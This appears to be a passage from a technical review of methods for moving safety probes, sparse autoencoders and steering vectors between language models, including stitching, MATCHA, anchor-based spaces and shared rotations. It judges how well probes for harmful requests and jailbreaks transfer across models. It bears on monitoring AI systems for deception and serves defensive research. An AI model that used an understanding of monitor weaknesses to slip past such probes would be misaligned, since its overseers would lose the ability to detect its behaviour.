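The stitches trained on the task often failed to match a layer to itself, even though their training started from the direct match, which always passes this test. To find out why, the researchers trained a detector for each layer to separate ordinary activations from abnormal ones. The task-trained stitches mostly produced activations that the detector could distinguish from the receiver's own, often perfectly, yet the hybrids remained accurate. Direct matching produced no hybrids that were accurate but had abnormal activations.

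Direct matching would also prevent some of the successes that Smith and colleagues describe. In one experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch to shift every label by one, so that the hybrid classified an image of a 7 as an 8. This worked well at later layers. A directly matched stitch would have left the activations unchanged, and the hybrid would still have classified the 7 as a 7. With plain patches of colour, a directly matched stitch would have reproduced the receiver's activations on images without digits, so it could not have learned to pair red with 0. With random noise, the stitch would have had no receiver activations to match, because no image corresponds to the noise.

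But direct matching can still produce a misleading map when two features happen to occur together in the fitting data. If every 0 in the fitting images is on red, least squares can predict the receiver's shape coordinates from the sender's colour coordinates, and the map will look good until the colours change. Similarly, if harmful requests in the fitting text always contain alarming words, a map for a safety probe could predict the source's response to harmful intent from the target's response to those words. The remedy is to fit and test the map on text where alarming words don't always indicate harmful intent, as in XSTest.

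Direct matching can also be too strict. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes matching activations at the junction and at the layers after it, up to the one before the output. The 2026 version attributes the successes of Smith and colleagues to the fact that ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes each network ignores.

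Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which have only a few possible answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so moving a few clusters around should be much less likely to produce good predictions. The results for vision transformers are still a reason for some caution, because even direct matching was little better than guessing when used to find the corresponding layer across networks.

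### Stitching language models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues used direct matching to stitch language models together, then tested the hybrids on next-token prediction. They never trained the maps on that task, so good results can't come from fitting the maps to it. They tested three pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same series: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

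For each pair, they trained a map up to the larger model and a map down to the smaller one at the same time. Let s be the smaller model's activation and t the larger model's activation on the same token, with up(s) = F s + f and down(t) = G t + g. The training loss is

err(up(s), t) + err(down(t), s) + α·err(down(up(s)), s) + α·err(up(down(t)), t)

where err is the mean squared error. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The last two are the inversion penalty, which rewards the maps for undoing each other. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 after trying several values. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of web text and tested them on another 1,000.

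The results below are average prediction losses, where lower is better. The percentages compare each hybrid with the model that finishes the computation.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Larger, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+5%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) | 2.81 (+1%) |
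| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these hybrids as close to the original models, but this overstates how well some of them perform. The loss is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.92, as when Gemma 2B feeds Gemma 9B, means that the correct next token typically gets only about 40% of the probability it had before. When the smaller GPT-2 model feeds the larger one, it gets 73%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the weaker model in each pair. This fits GPT-2, where the hybrid does almost as well as the smaller model alone, but the other two hybrids do worse than either of the models they combine.

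The "larger into smaller" column is the relevant one for transferring a probe from a smaller model to a larger one, because the larger model's activations have to pass to the smaller model's probe. The increases in that column are the lower ones, at 8% to 17%. The last column shows only that the larger model's activations survive compression to the smaller width, which could be true even if the smaller model had never learned the same features.

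### Transferring sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features, most of which are zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or the last comma in a list. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tried to reuse one. They mapped the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, ran the smaller model's autoencoder on it, and mapped the rebuilt activation back. As with a probe, the maps can be folded into the autoencoder's weights.

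The transferred autoencoders reconstructed activations poorly without further training. In Gemma, the original autoencoder left 21% of the variation in the smaller model's activations unexplained, while the transferred one left 42% unexplained in the larger model. The unexplained share rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia.

Part of the reason is the rank limit mentioned earlier, which keeps transferred features from spanning more dimensions than the smaller model has. Pythia 70M has a width of 512 and Pythia 160M a width of 768, so the transferred autoencoder can't detect anything in at least 256 of the larger model's dimensions, however many features it has. This limit doesn't rule out transferring a probe for a particular concept, since a single probe needs only one direction.

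The transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training. To explain about 90% of the variation in Pythia 160M's activations, they needed 30% to 50% less computation than autoencoders trained from scratch. That comparison includes fitting the maps, which took only about 1% as much computation as training an autoencoder. A safety team could likewise start with old probes and improve them once it has labels for the new model.

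### Which probes and features survived

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight binary classification datasets, moving them from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. After transfer, a probe trained on the smaller model's full activations was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. This is good evidence that probes can transfer, although the comparison probe was itself trained on a very small model and all the labels described the text.

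They also tested probes that read only 1 to 50 autoencoder features. Most did much better than random features after transfer, but those for identifying programming languages and human languages did poorly. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features brought accuracy almost back to native levels. The features therefore still carried the information, but the old probe's weights or threshold did not transfer. Retraining, however, requires labels on the target model.

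To find out which features transfer best, the researchers had a language model write several versions of each sentence with the same structure but a different meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to predicting the next token matched before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while some semantic features transferred very well and others hardly at all.

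That pattern is discouraging for safety probes, because harm and deception are matters of meaning. But the evidence is rough, because the rewritten sentences were sometimes faulty and a feature counts as semantic just because it is missing from one version.

### Steering worked for some languages

Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors meant to make Gemma reply in a language other than English. The table shows how often Gemma 9B replied in the intended language for 6 of the 20 languages they tried.

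| Language | Vector computed on Gemma 9B | Vector transferred from Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The French result is odd because the native vector failed and the transferred one worked. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues summarise transfer as the transferred vector's score divided by the native vector's score, capped at 1, so these languages count as complete successes even though their native vectors barely worked.

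Transfer was better for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the maps. That text may have had too little Greek or Czech for the maps to learn the relevant directions, much as a brain alignment fitted on data from one finger failed on the others. The smaller model may also know these languages less well. When transferred the other way, from 9B to 2B, the Greek vector worked 48% of the time, which suggests that a lack of Greek in the fitting text isn't the whole explanation.

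Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred even less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, where special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. The maps' training data contained no such markers. A safety probe that reads chat prompts at the same position could have the same problem.

### Outside a single family

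Chen and colleagues pair only models from the same family, which share a tokenizer, a developer and a general design. They leave pairs from different families to future work. Their results are therefore evidence about moving a probe to a larger model in the same series, but give little indication of how well moving one between, say, Gemma and Qwen would work.

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, stitched Pythia to RWKV, a recurrent model that carries forward a fixed-size summary instead of attending to every earlier token. They trained a small adapter to pass activations in both directions and left both models unchanged. A hybrid with the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. But no hybrid matched Pythia, and the hybrids became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which was unlike the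 adapter's training text.

Kotama and colleagues chose two models with the same tokenizer, width and number of layers to make the task easier. Both models also began training on the same 825-gigabyte collection of text. The experiment shows that activations can pass between very different architectures, but not whether they still can when the tokenizers and training data also differ, as they usually do when a developer wants to move a probe to another company's model.

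## Which layers should be matched, and on what text should the map be fitted?

Matching layers at the same relative depth transfers probes about as well as most of the more elaborate methods, but the choice of fitting text can make a large difference. The developer has to make both choices before fitting the map, because they determine which pairs of activations it is fitted on.

### Ways to match layers

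Suppose a probe reads layer 20 of a 28-layer source model and the target has 36 layers. Matching by relative depth picks the layer that is the same fraction of the way through the target. That is 20 × 36/28 = 25.7, or layer 25 after rounding down. Matching backwards from the last layer picks layer 28, because layer 20 is eight layers before the end of the source. When the target is shallower than the source, matching backwards leaves the earliest source layers without a counterpart. With a 16-layer target, these would be the first 12 layers.

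Other methods match layers by comparing their activations. A developer can compute a similarity score, such as CKA, for every pair of source and target layers, then either choose the most similar target layer or give more weight to layers with higher scores. Optimal transport, which some neuroscientists use to match voxels, matches all the layers jointly. Its hierarchical version first matches the coordinates within each pair of layers and assigns the pair a cost based on how well they match. It then uses these costs to distribute each source layer's weight across the target layers.

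The best evidence for matching layers by relative depth comes from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025). Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For every pair of models, the neighbours tended to overlap most between layers at similar relative depths. In one example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of a text's ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none, so a layer can match one at a similar relative depth in another company's model better than it matches a distant layer in its own.

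Relative depth is still only a rough guide. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13 rather than layer 20.

### MATCHA learns the match

Sudakov and colleagues built a method called MATCHA that learns which layers correspond. The model that owns the probe is the source here, although they call it the target. MATCHA predicts the source's activations from the target's in five steps:

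1. Run a prompt through the target and keep the last token's activation at every layer, t₁, t₂ and so on.
2. Multiply each tⱼ by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector kⱼ, called a key. Each source layer ℓ has a learned vector qℓ, called a query, which is the same for all prompts.
3. Compute the score qℓ · kⱼ / √d for every target layer j, where d is the length of the keys. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights αℓⱼ that add up to 1.
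4. Add up the target's activations using these weights, and multiply by a learned matrix W that all layers share: zℓ = W sumⱼ αℓⱼ tⱼ.
5. Add the output of a small neural network N, which all layers also share, to get the prediction: ŝℓ = zℓ + N(zℓ).

For example, if three target layers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights can differ between prompts because the keys depend on the activations. Training adjusts all the learned parts together to minimise the squared error over every source layer. Before training, the researchers rescale each layer so that layers with large activations don't dominate.

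MATCHA was tested on seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 42 ordered pairs. The maps were fitted using only the prompts from LIMA, a varied collection with 1,030 training conversations, and some prompts were held back for validation. The transferred probes predict when a model will answer a TriviaQA question wrongly. The table shows the average AUROC of the source model's best probe after transfer.

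| Method | Models of equal depth | Probe moved to a deeper model | Probe moved to a shallower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Backwards from the last layer | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Hierarchical optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Command-V | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Weights from CKA | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

MATCHA has the highest average in every column, but its lead over matching by relative depth almost disappears when the probe moves to a deeper model. Developers often care about this case because newer models tend to be larger. All the scores are low. An AUROC of 0.66 means the probe misranks about a third of the pairs of right and wrong answers. The comparison includes no native probe, so we can't calculate what share of a native probe's performance the transferred probe keeps.

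It is also unclear whose mistakes the transferred probes detect. Sudakov and colleagues trained each model's probe to predict whether that model's own answers were right or wrong, but their description doesn't make clear whose answers they marked when they tested the transferred probes. If they marked the target's answers, they ran the test a developer would want, although a probe could still score well by recognising hard questions. If they reused the source's answers, the scores show only that the target's activations help predict the source's mistakes.

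### What made the difference

The feature map (steps 4 and 5) mattered more than the layer match. Command-V and the relative-depth baseline both match layers by relative depth. Command-V fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, while the baseline uses MATCHA's shared feature map, which raises AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06. Learning the layer match adds at most another 0.04.

Sharing the map probably helps because the data are limited. With one token per prompt, a separate regression gets at most about 1,000 pairs, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of the seven models. A shared map gets a pair for every layer of every prompt.

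Letting the layer weights vary with the prompt made almost no difference to the probes' scores. Averaged over all 42 pairs, MATCHA scored 0.677, and a version that fixed the weights at their averages over held-out prompts scored 0.674.

The CKA baseline may have scored low because it blended nearly all the target's layers. It gets its weights by putting the CKA values through a softmax. CKA lies between 0 and 1, so unless the researchers rescaled the values first, the most similar layer can get at most about 2.7 times the weight of the least similar one. Using only the most similar layer might work much better.

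A map that predicts activations accurately doesn't necessarily move probes well. Sudakov and colleagues measured how often the source's true activation on a held-out prompt was the one nearest to the map's prediction. The rate was 3% to 4% for optimal transport and 54% to 63% for Command-V. Yet probes moved by optimal transport scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than those moved by Command-V, and nearly matched those moved by relative depth.

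### Why generation needs more than a probe does

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran a much harder test, in which one model generates text through another model's output head. They fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and gave the hybrids 100 multiple-choice exam questions. On their own, Qwen answered 70% correctly and Llama 58%.

| Where the map connects the models | Qwen into Llama's head | Llama into Qwen's head |
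|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three quarters of the way through | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

At the last layer, the hybrids did as well as the model that supplied the activations, but at middle layers they produced fragments of rare words instead of an answer. Gorbett and Jana conclude that compatibility between models is confined to the output stage and isn't evidence of shared reasoning.

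This conclusion is too strong for the middle layers. As they describe it, the mapped activation goes straight to the receiver's output head, skipping the receiver's remaining layers. But the head is trained to decode only the final layer. Even a perfect map would just reproduce the receiver's own middle-layer activation, which the head might not be able to decode. The missing control is to feed Llama's own middle-layer activations directly to Llama's head. Chen and colleagues ran the receiver's remaining layers, and their hybrids could still predict text, though less well than the larger model alone.

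Gorbett and Jana also report that the middle-layer maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision. A linear map with about 4,000 inputs can fit 1.55 million pairs that closely only if the two sets of activations have an exact linear relationship. The reported precision more likely describes how accurately the computer solved the equations, in which case it doesn't show how well the middle layers align.

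A probe may still work when the map is too inaccurate for generation. The predicted source activation is ŝ = s + e, where s is the true activation and e is the map's error. This error changes the score of a probe with weight vector w by w · e, so any error at right angles to w has no effect. The same error changes the next-token scores by Λe, where Λ is the readout matrix. There are tens of thousands of these scores, one for each token, and an error in almost any direction will alter some of them. Generation also feeds each chosen token back into the model, so mistakes can accumulate.

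Suppose a map explains 90% of the variance along the probe's direction w but only 30% along every other direction. The transferred probe's scores would correlate at about 0.95 with the original ones, but the model would probably fail to generate coherent text from the mapped activations.

The MATCHA results support using the middle layers. In a second version of the test, Sudakov and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose which of the source model's probes to transfer. With MATCHA, the best probes for six of the seven source models read layers between about 40% and 75% of the way through the model, while Gemma's mostly read earlier layers. With fixed layer weights, choosing probes this way raised the average AUROC from 0.674 to 0.703, a bigger gain than came from using MATCHA instead of relative depth. But it requires labels for the transferred activations, which a developer may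 not have.

### Token positions and tokenizers

Most of these studies pair the activations of the last token. Each token's activation can reflect only the text up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

The drawback is that the last token's activation can depend heavily on how the text ends. In Wolfram and Schein's example, many of the neighbouring texts that Llama and Gemma shared at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. In a chat prompt, the last token is usually part of the formatting and is the same every time. A map fitted on that token's activations, like MATCHA's, suits a probe that reads a request just before the model replies, but a probe that monitors the reply would read activations unlike any the map was fitted on.

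Fitting on every token covers more positions but requires a rule for pairing tokens. Gorbett and Jana pair each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's first token that ends at the same character or later. If the receiver splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and the sender splits it into "unh" and "appy", the rule pairs "un" with "unh" and "happy" with "appy". The first pair is slightly mismatched because "unh" includes an extra letter.

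Tokenizer differences were a serious obstacle to generation. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched exactly correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text, as scored by two other language models. Other factors also matter. Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Nemo match on 67% of tokens, but the generated text scored 4.1 out of 10 in one direction and 1.9 in the other.

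Probes may be less sensitive to tokenizer mismatch, since they don't have to choose particular tokens. Gemma is a useful test because its tokenizer differs so much from those of Llama and Qwen. The mismatch is the same in both directions, so if it were the main obstacle, moving probes to Gemma should be about as hard as moving them from Gemma. With MATCHA's fixed layer weights, probes moved to Gemma averaged 0.66, close to the overall average, while probes moved from Gemma averaged only 0.60, possibly because Gemma's own probes are weaker.

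### How much text, and what kind

A few thousand texts may be enough if the map uses every token. When Gorbett and Jana fitted maps from Olmo 3 7B to Llama 3 8B, the error on new text fell quickly up to about 1,000 training examples and then levelled off. They attribute a rise in training error beyond that point to overfitting, but training error normally rises when a map of fixed size has more examples to fit. Their 4,000 exam questions yielded 1.55 million token pairs, nearly 400 per question. A thousand such texts would therefore give hundreds of thousands of pairs, compared with a thousand if the map used only last tokens.

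The kind of text used to fit the map matters too. Gorbett and Jana used a linear map to apply classifiers trained on one embedding model (a model that turns a whole text into a single vector) to another. They fitted the map on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then tried adding 128 texts from the classification task. The table shows accuracy averaged over three pairs of models.

| Task | Guessing | Map from generic text | With 128 task texts added | Classifier on its own model |
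|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 17% | 61% | 84% | 96% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 33% | 56% | 62% | 68% |
| Type of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) | 7% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| News topic (AG News) | 25% | 79% | 89% | 93% |

Gorbett and Jana say that the generic map recovers most of the accuracy. On average, the classifiers kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, so the claim is fair, but the loss is substantial. Adding the 128 texts raised that share to about 90%. These texts need no labels, so adding them takes little work.

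The result agrees with the work on brains, where alignments fitted on varied films generalised better than those fitted on a few kinds of stimulus. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that their Wikipedia maps fitted less well on texts that express the concepts being probed. For a jailbreak probe, the natural remedy is to mix unlabelled jailbreak attempts into a broad collection of ordinary text. This is harder for deception, because researchers can't be sure which texts make a model's activations represent its own intent to deceive.

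### Linear or nonlinear maps

A nonlinear map can capture relationships that a linear one misses, but this has helped probes only slightly. Removing the small neural network in step 5 lowers MATCHA's average AUROC over the 42 pairs from 0.677 to 0.664. The version without the network ranked first among all the methods in 11 pairs, and the full version in 9. The network helped much more with predicting the source's activations. An ordinary neural network that took all the target's layers at once, with no separate layer match, averaged 0.641, probably because it was too flexible for about 1,000 prompts.

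A linear map is also easier to use, because a developer can fold it into the probe. With fixed layer weights and no neural network, the transferred version of a probe at source layer ℓ is

score = sumⱼ αℓⱼ (Wᵀw) · tⱼ + b

where b includes any constant from the rescaling, and Wᵀw absorbs any common scale. If the rescaling differs between target layers, each layer's weight changes accordingly. The transferred probe reads the same direction at several layers of the target and adds up the results. Linear maps also suit probes that average over several tokens, as Tsatsos's do, because mapping the average activation gives the same result as averaging the mapped activations. A nonlinear map generally lacks this property and has to run on every input, although MATCHA takes only about 0.06 milliseconds each time.

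## Can one shared space serve many models, including a new one?

One shared space can serve several models, and a developer can add a new model to it using only unlabelled text. In the main test that included safety concepts, probes transferred well among four model families but poorly to a fifth. Some of the high scores may come from probes recognising datasets rather than concepts.

### One map per model instead of one per pair

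Suppose a developer has five models and wants to move probes from any of them to any other. That takes 5 × 4 = 20 separate maps, and a sixth model adds ten more. With a shared space, each model needs only one map, provided the map can be reversed, as a rotation can. Adding a sixth model then takes one more map.

*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) also points out that translating between two models through a shared space gives the same result whichever other models the translation passes through. Regression maps between pairs of models lack this property because each map shrinks its predictions, so a detour through another model shrinks them twice. If rotations R₁, R₂ and R₃ map three models into a shared space, the direct translation from the first model to the third is R₃ᵀR₁. Going through the second model gives R₃ᵀR₂R₂ᵀR₁, which is the same because R₂R₂ᵀ = I.

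Researchers can fit these rotations with generalised Procrustes analysis, the algorithm used in hyperalignment. The models' activations must first have the same width, so *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) pads the narrower ones with zeros.

The savings are greatest for a developer whose probes come from several models. If all the probes come from one source model, each new target needs only one map, with or without a shared space.

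### Describing a text by its similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe any other input x by how similar its activation h(x) is to the activation of each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_N)))

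Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the following example with three anchors, the second model's activations are the first model's activations rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in length.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
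| Anchor 3 | (0.6, −0.8) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| New text | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |
| New text's similarities to the anchors | (0.6, 0.8, −0.28) | (0.6, 0.8, −0.28) |

The two models give the new text different coordinates but the same description. A classifier trained on one model's descriptions can therefore run on the other's without changes.

This works because rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles. If the second model had instead stretched the first coordinate by a factor of ten, the angles would have changed and the description would have become (0.99, 0.13, 0.97). A constant shift also changes the angles, so researchers usually subtract an average activation first.

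The description has one entry per anchor, so models of different widths get descriptions of the same length. But N anchors can span at most N dimensions, and the description misses anything at right angles to all of them.

Moschella and colleagues tested this on two sets of English word vectors trained on different text. With 300 random anchors, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with about zero for the original coordinates.

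They also trained text classifiers on one language encoder and applied them to another, which is close to probe transfer. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Task | Same encoder, anchors | Different encoder, anchors | Different encoder, original coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88 | 76 | 21 |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 97 | 80 | 7 |
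| Positive or negative review | 85 | 72 | 50 |

Anchors made transfer possible, but the classifiers still lost 12 to 17 points. An existing probe also takes the source model's own coordinates as input, so a developer has to retrain it on the source's anchor similarities. This requires the old labelled examples but no labels for the target.

### Kim and Han's anchor space

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied this idea to five instruction-tuned language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. They studied ten concepts, including harmful requests (which they label "refusal"), toxicity, sycophancy and sentiment. The method has five steps:

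1. Run 300 anchor prompts through model m, 20 from each of 15 benchmark datasets. Take the last token's activation at one layer, subtract the average μₘ over the anchors, and scale each result to length 1. These vectors are the rows of a matrix Aₘ.
2. Place any text with activation h at Aₘ · unit(h − μₘ), where "unit" scales a vector to length 1. This is the list of its 300 anchor similarities.
3. For each concept and source model, compute the mean difference v from 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and place it at Aₘ · unit(v). This step leaves out μₘ because it cancels in a difference.
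4. Average these placed directions over the source models to get a single direction c in the shared space.
5. Run only the anchors through an unseen target u and compute Aᵤᵀc. This is a sum of the target's anchor activations, weighted by the entries of c, and it gives a direction in the target's own space.

The last step uses no labelled examples of the concept from the target model, but it isn't the exact inverse of step 3. Sending the target's own direction v into the shared space and back would give a multiple of AᵤᵀAᵤv, which shifts it towards the directions along which the anchors vary most. For example, if the anchors' squared entries add up to 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two axes are uncorrelated, the direction (1, 1) comes back as a multiple of (9, 1).

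Kim and Han used the reconstructed directions for steering. When they changed the steering strength on Mistral from −5 to +5, the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 64% to 86%. Mistral's own direction raised it from 58% to 89%, and a random direction from 79% to 82%. The reconstructed direction therefore had a larger effect than the random direction, but a smaller one than Mistral's own.

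For their main detection results, Kim and Han trained logistic-regression probes on the source models' anchor similarities and applied them to the target model's, without using the averaged direction. Each of the five models was the target in turn, with the other four as sources.

| Target | Mean AUROC over ten concepts | Accuracy at naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.93 | 83% |
| Qwen | 0.95 | 86% |
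| Mistral | 0.96 | 84% |
| Phi | 0.95 | 80% |
| Gemma | 0.74 | 16% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 10% |

The first four targets averaged an AUROC of 0.95. The directions from step 3 were also similar across these four models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between pairs. Between Gemma and the other four, the average was only 0.19.

Combining several source models hardly improved detection. On Mistral, probes trained on Qwen alone reached an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.956 for probes trained on all four source models. Cutting the anchors from 300 to 75 also made little difference, with an AUROC of 0.952. Those 75 anchors can cover at most 75 of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, which suggests that the probes rely on fairly coarse differences between texts.

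### Why Gemma is an exception

Gemma's mismatch with the other models varies by concept. The cosine between its direction and theirs was about 0.62 for mathematics, only 0.23 to 0.30 for harmful requests, and slightly negative for factual questions. AUROC for harmful requests was 0.80 on Gemma, compared with an average of 0.95 on the other four targets.

The ten-way classifier recognised 87% of Gemma's harmful requests and 56% of its science questions, but no more than 7% of the examples of any other concept. It recognised only 1% of the mathematics questions, yet the separate probe for mathematics had an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma. This is probably because Gemma's texts keep much of their order along the mathematics direction but sit in a different part of the shared space. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, but it could make an alarm with a fixed threshold fail in the same way as the ten-way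 classifier.

Probes transferred much better from Gemma than to it. Probes trained only on Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, close to the 0.94 for probes trained only on Llama. Gemma's directions had an average cosine of only 0.20 with Mistral's, so low similarity between directions doesn't mean a probe will fail.

It is unclear why Gemma differs. Its activations may be stretched relative to the other models', which would change the anchor similarities even if a linear map could correct the stretching. Sudakov and colleagues fitted maps instead of using anchors, and their probes did about as well on Gemma as on other targets, so the problem may lie in the anchor method. A developer could look for such a mismatch without labels by comparing the anchors' similarities to one another in the new model with those in the old ones.

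### Do these probes detect the concept or the dataset?

For four of Kim and Han's ten concepts, the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. The toxicity probe, for instance, separates toxic online comments from news articles, so a probe that only recognised news writing would score almost perfectly. Mathematics, science and factual questions have the same problem. Across the four well-aligned targets, these four concepts average an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the six whose positive and negative examples share a dataset. The 0.92 average is a fairer summary of the result, and it is still high.

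The ten-way test is even more vulnerable to a classifier that recognises datasets rather than concepts. Kim and Han used only positive examples, to keep the classifier from exploiting differences between the negative sets. But the positives come from nine datasets, so recognising the dataset is enough to name nearly every concept. The only two concepts that share a dataset are gender bias and racial bias, and the classifier mostly failed to separate them on three of the four well-aligned targets. On Mistral, it recognised 100% of the gender examples and 1% of the race examples. Kim and Han take this as a sign that the two kinds of bias occupy the same region of the shared space, but we would see the same pattern if the classifier had only learned to recognise datasets.

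The anchors could make this easier, because some come from the same datasets as the test examples. Kim and Han checked that no anchor appears word for word in the test sets. Even so, high similarity to 20 anchors from a set of school mathematics problems could indicate that a new text comes from that set.

The results on harmful requests are better evidence, because both classes come from one dataset and Kim and Han also tested the probe on two others. Across the four well-aligned targets, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench is the cleaner test because XSTest also supplied some of the anchors. Kim and Han attribute part of the lower score to borderline prompts in JailbreakBench's harmless class, such as a request for a story about a heroin user.

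The choice of layers also used labels from the target. For each model, Kim and Han picked the layer whose concept directions agreed best with those of the other families, and computing those directions required labelled examples from every model. This selection could inflate the agreement of 0.79, since it maximised that agreement. It hardly affected detection, though. When they used the layer five eighths of the way through every model, the average AUROC over all five targets was 0.91, versus 0.90 with the selected layers.

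Kim and Han don't report results for native probes, so we can't calculate how much of their performance the transferred probes keep. The emotion probe's AUROC of 0.77 on the four well-aligned targets, for example, could reflect poor transfer or a concept that is hard to detect in any model. All ten concepts are also properties of the text, so the results provide little evidence about detecting a target's own deception.

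### A shared space for five architectures

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tests a more varied set of models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Four are transformers from different organisations. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text, as RWKV does. The paper uses "probes" to mean short test texts, not classifiers, so its main results concern how well the models' activations match. It doesn't transfer any safety probes.

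They averaged each text's activations over its tokens, reduced them to 100 dimensions and fitted one rotation per model. To test the shared space, they took a held-out text's position from one model and checked whether the nearest of 32 texts from another model was the same text. Guessing would succeed 3% of the time. They compared the shared space with a separate least-squares map for every ordered pair of models.

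| Layers and texts | Shared space | Separate maps |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, first set of texts | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Last layer, second set of texts | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Middle layers, first set of texts | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

The shared space's advantage at the last layer may have little to do with sharing. Each separate map had up to 4.2 million entries, and Gabriel and colleagues fitted it on only 128 texts without a ridge penalty, which makes overfitting more likely. The shared space allowed only rotations of 100 dimensions. A fairer comparison would use a separate Procrustes rotation or ridge map for each pair of models.

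The failure in the middle layers matters more for safety probes, which often read those layers. It may be partly due to the shape of the activations, since two directions held at least 98% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers. A rotation can't rescale individual directions, whereas least squares can amplify directions with less variance that help the prediction. Shared spaces don't always fail in the middle layers, as Kim and Han found good agreement between them in four families after centring the activations and scaling them to the same length.

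Mamba's different design wasn't a serious obstacle. Before any alignment, the texts that were nearest neighbours differed more between Mamba and the transformers than among the transformers themselves. But the best of the 20 separate maps, between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2, scored 0.97. The least accurate pairing in the shared space, Mamba with Qwen, still scored above 0.75.

The space worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Gabriel and colleagues fitted it on eight categories of mostly ordinary English, then tested it on pools of ten texts, where guessing would score 0.10. It scored 0.90 on commands and on plain lists but 0.30 on mathematical expressions. A follow-up suggests that the problem was symbols rather than numbers, since the space scored 0.81 on prose full of numbers and 0.24 on dense notation.

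Fitting on more varied text solved a similar problem in a separate comparison. Adding source code and foreign-language text raised the score on those categories from 0.45 to 0.84, while the score on the original categories fell by only 0.02. More varied text might also help a probe that has to detect jailbreaks hidden in code or unusual notation.

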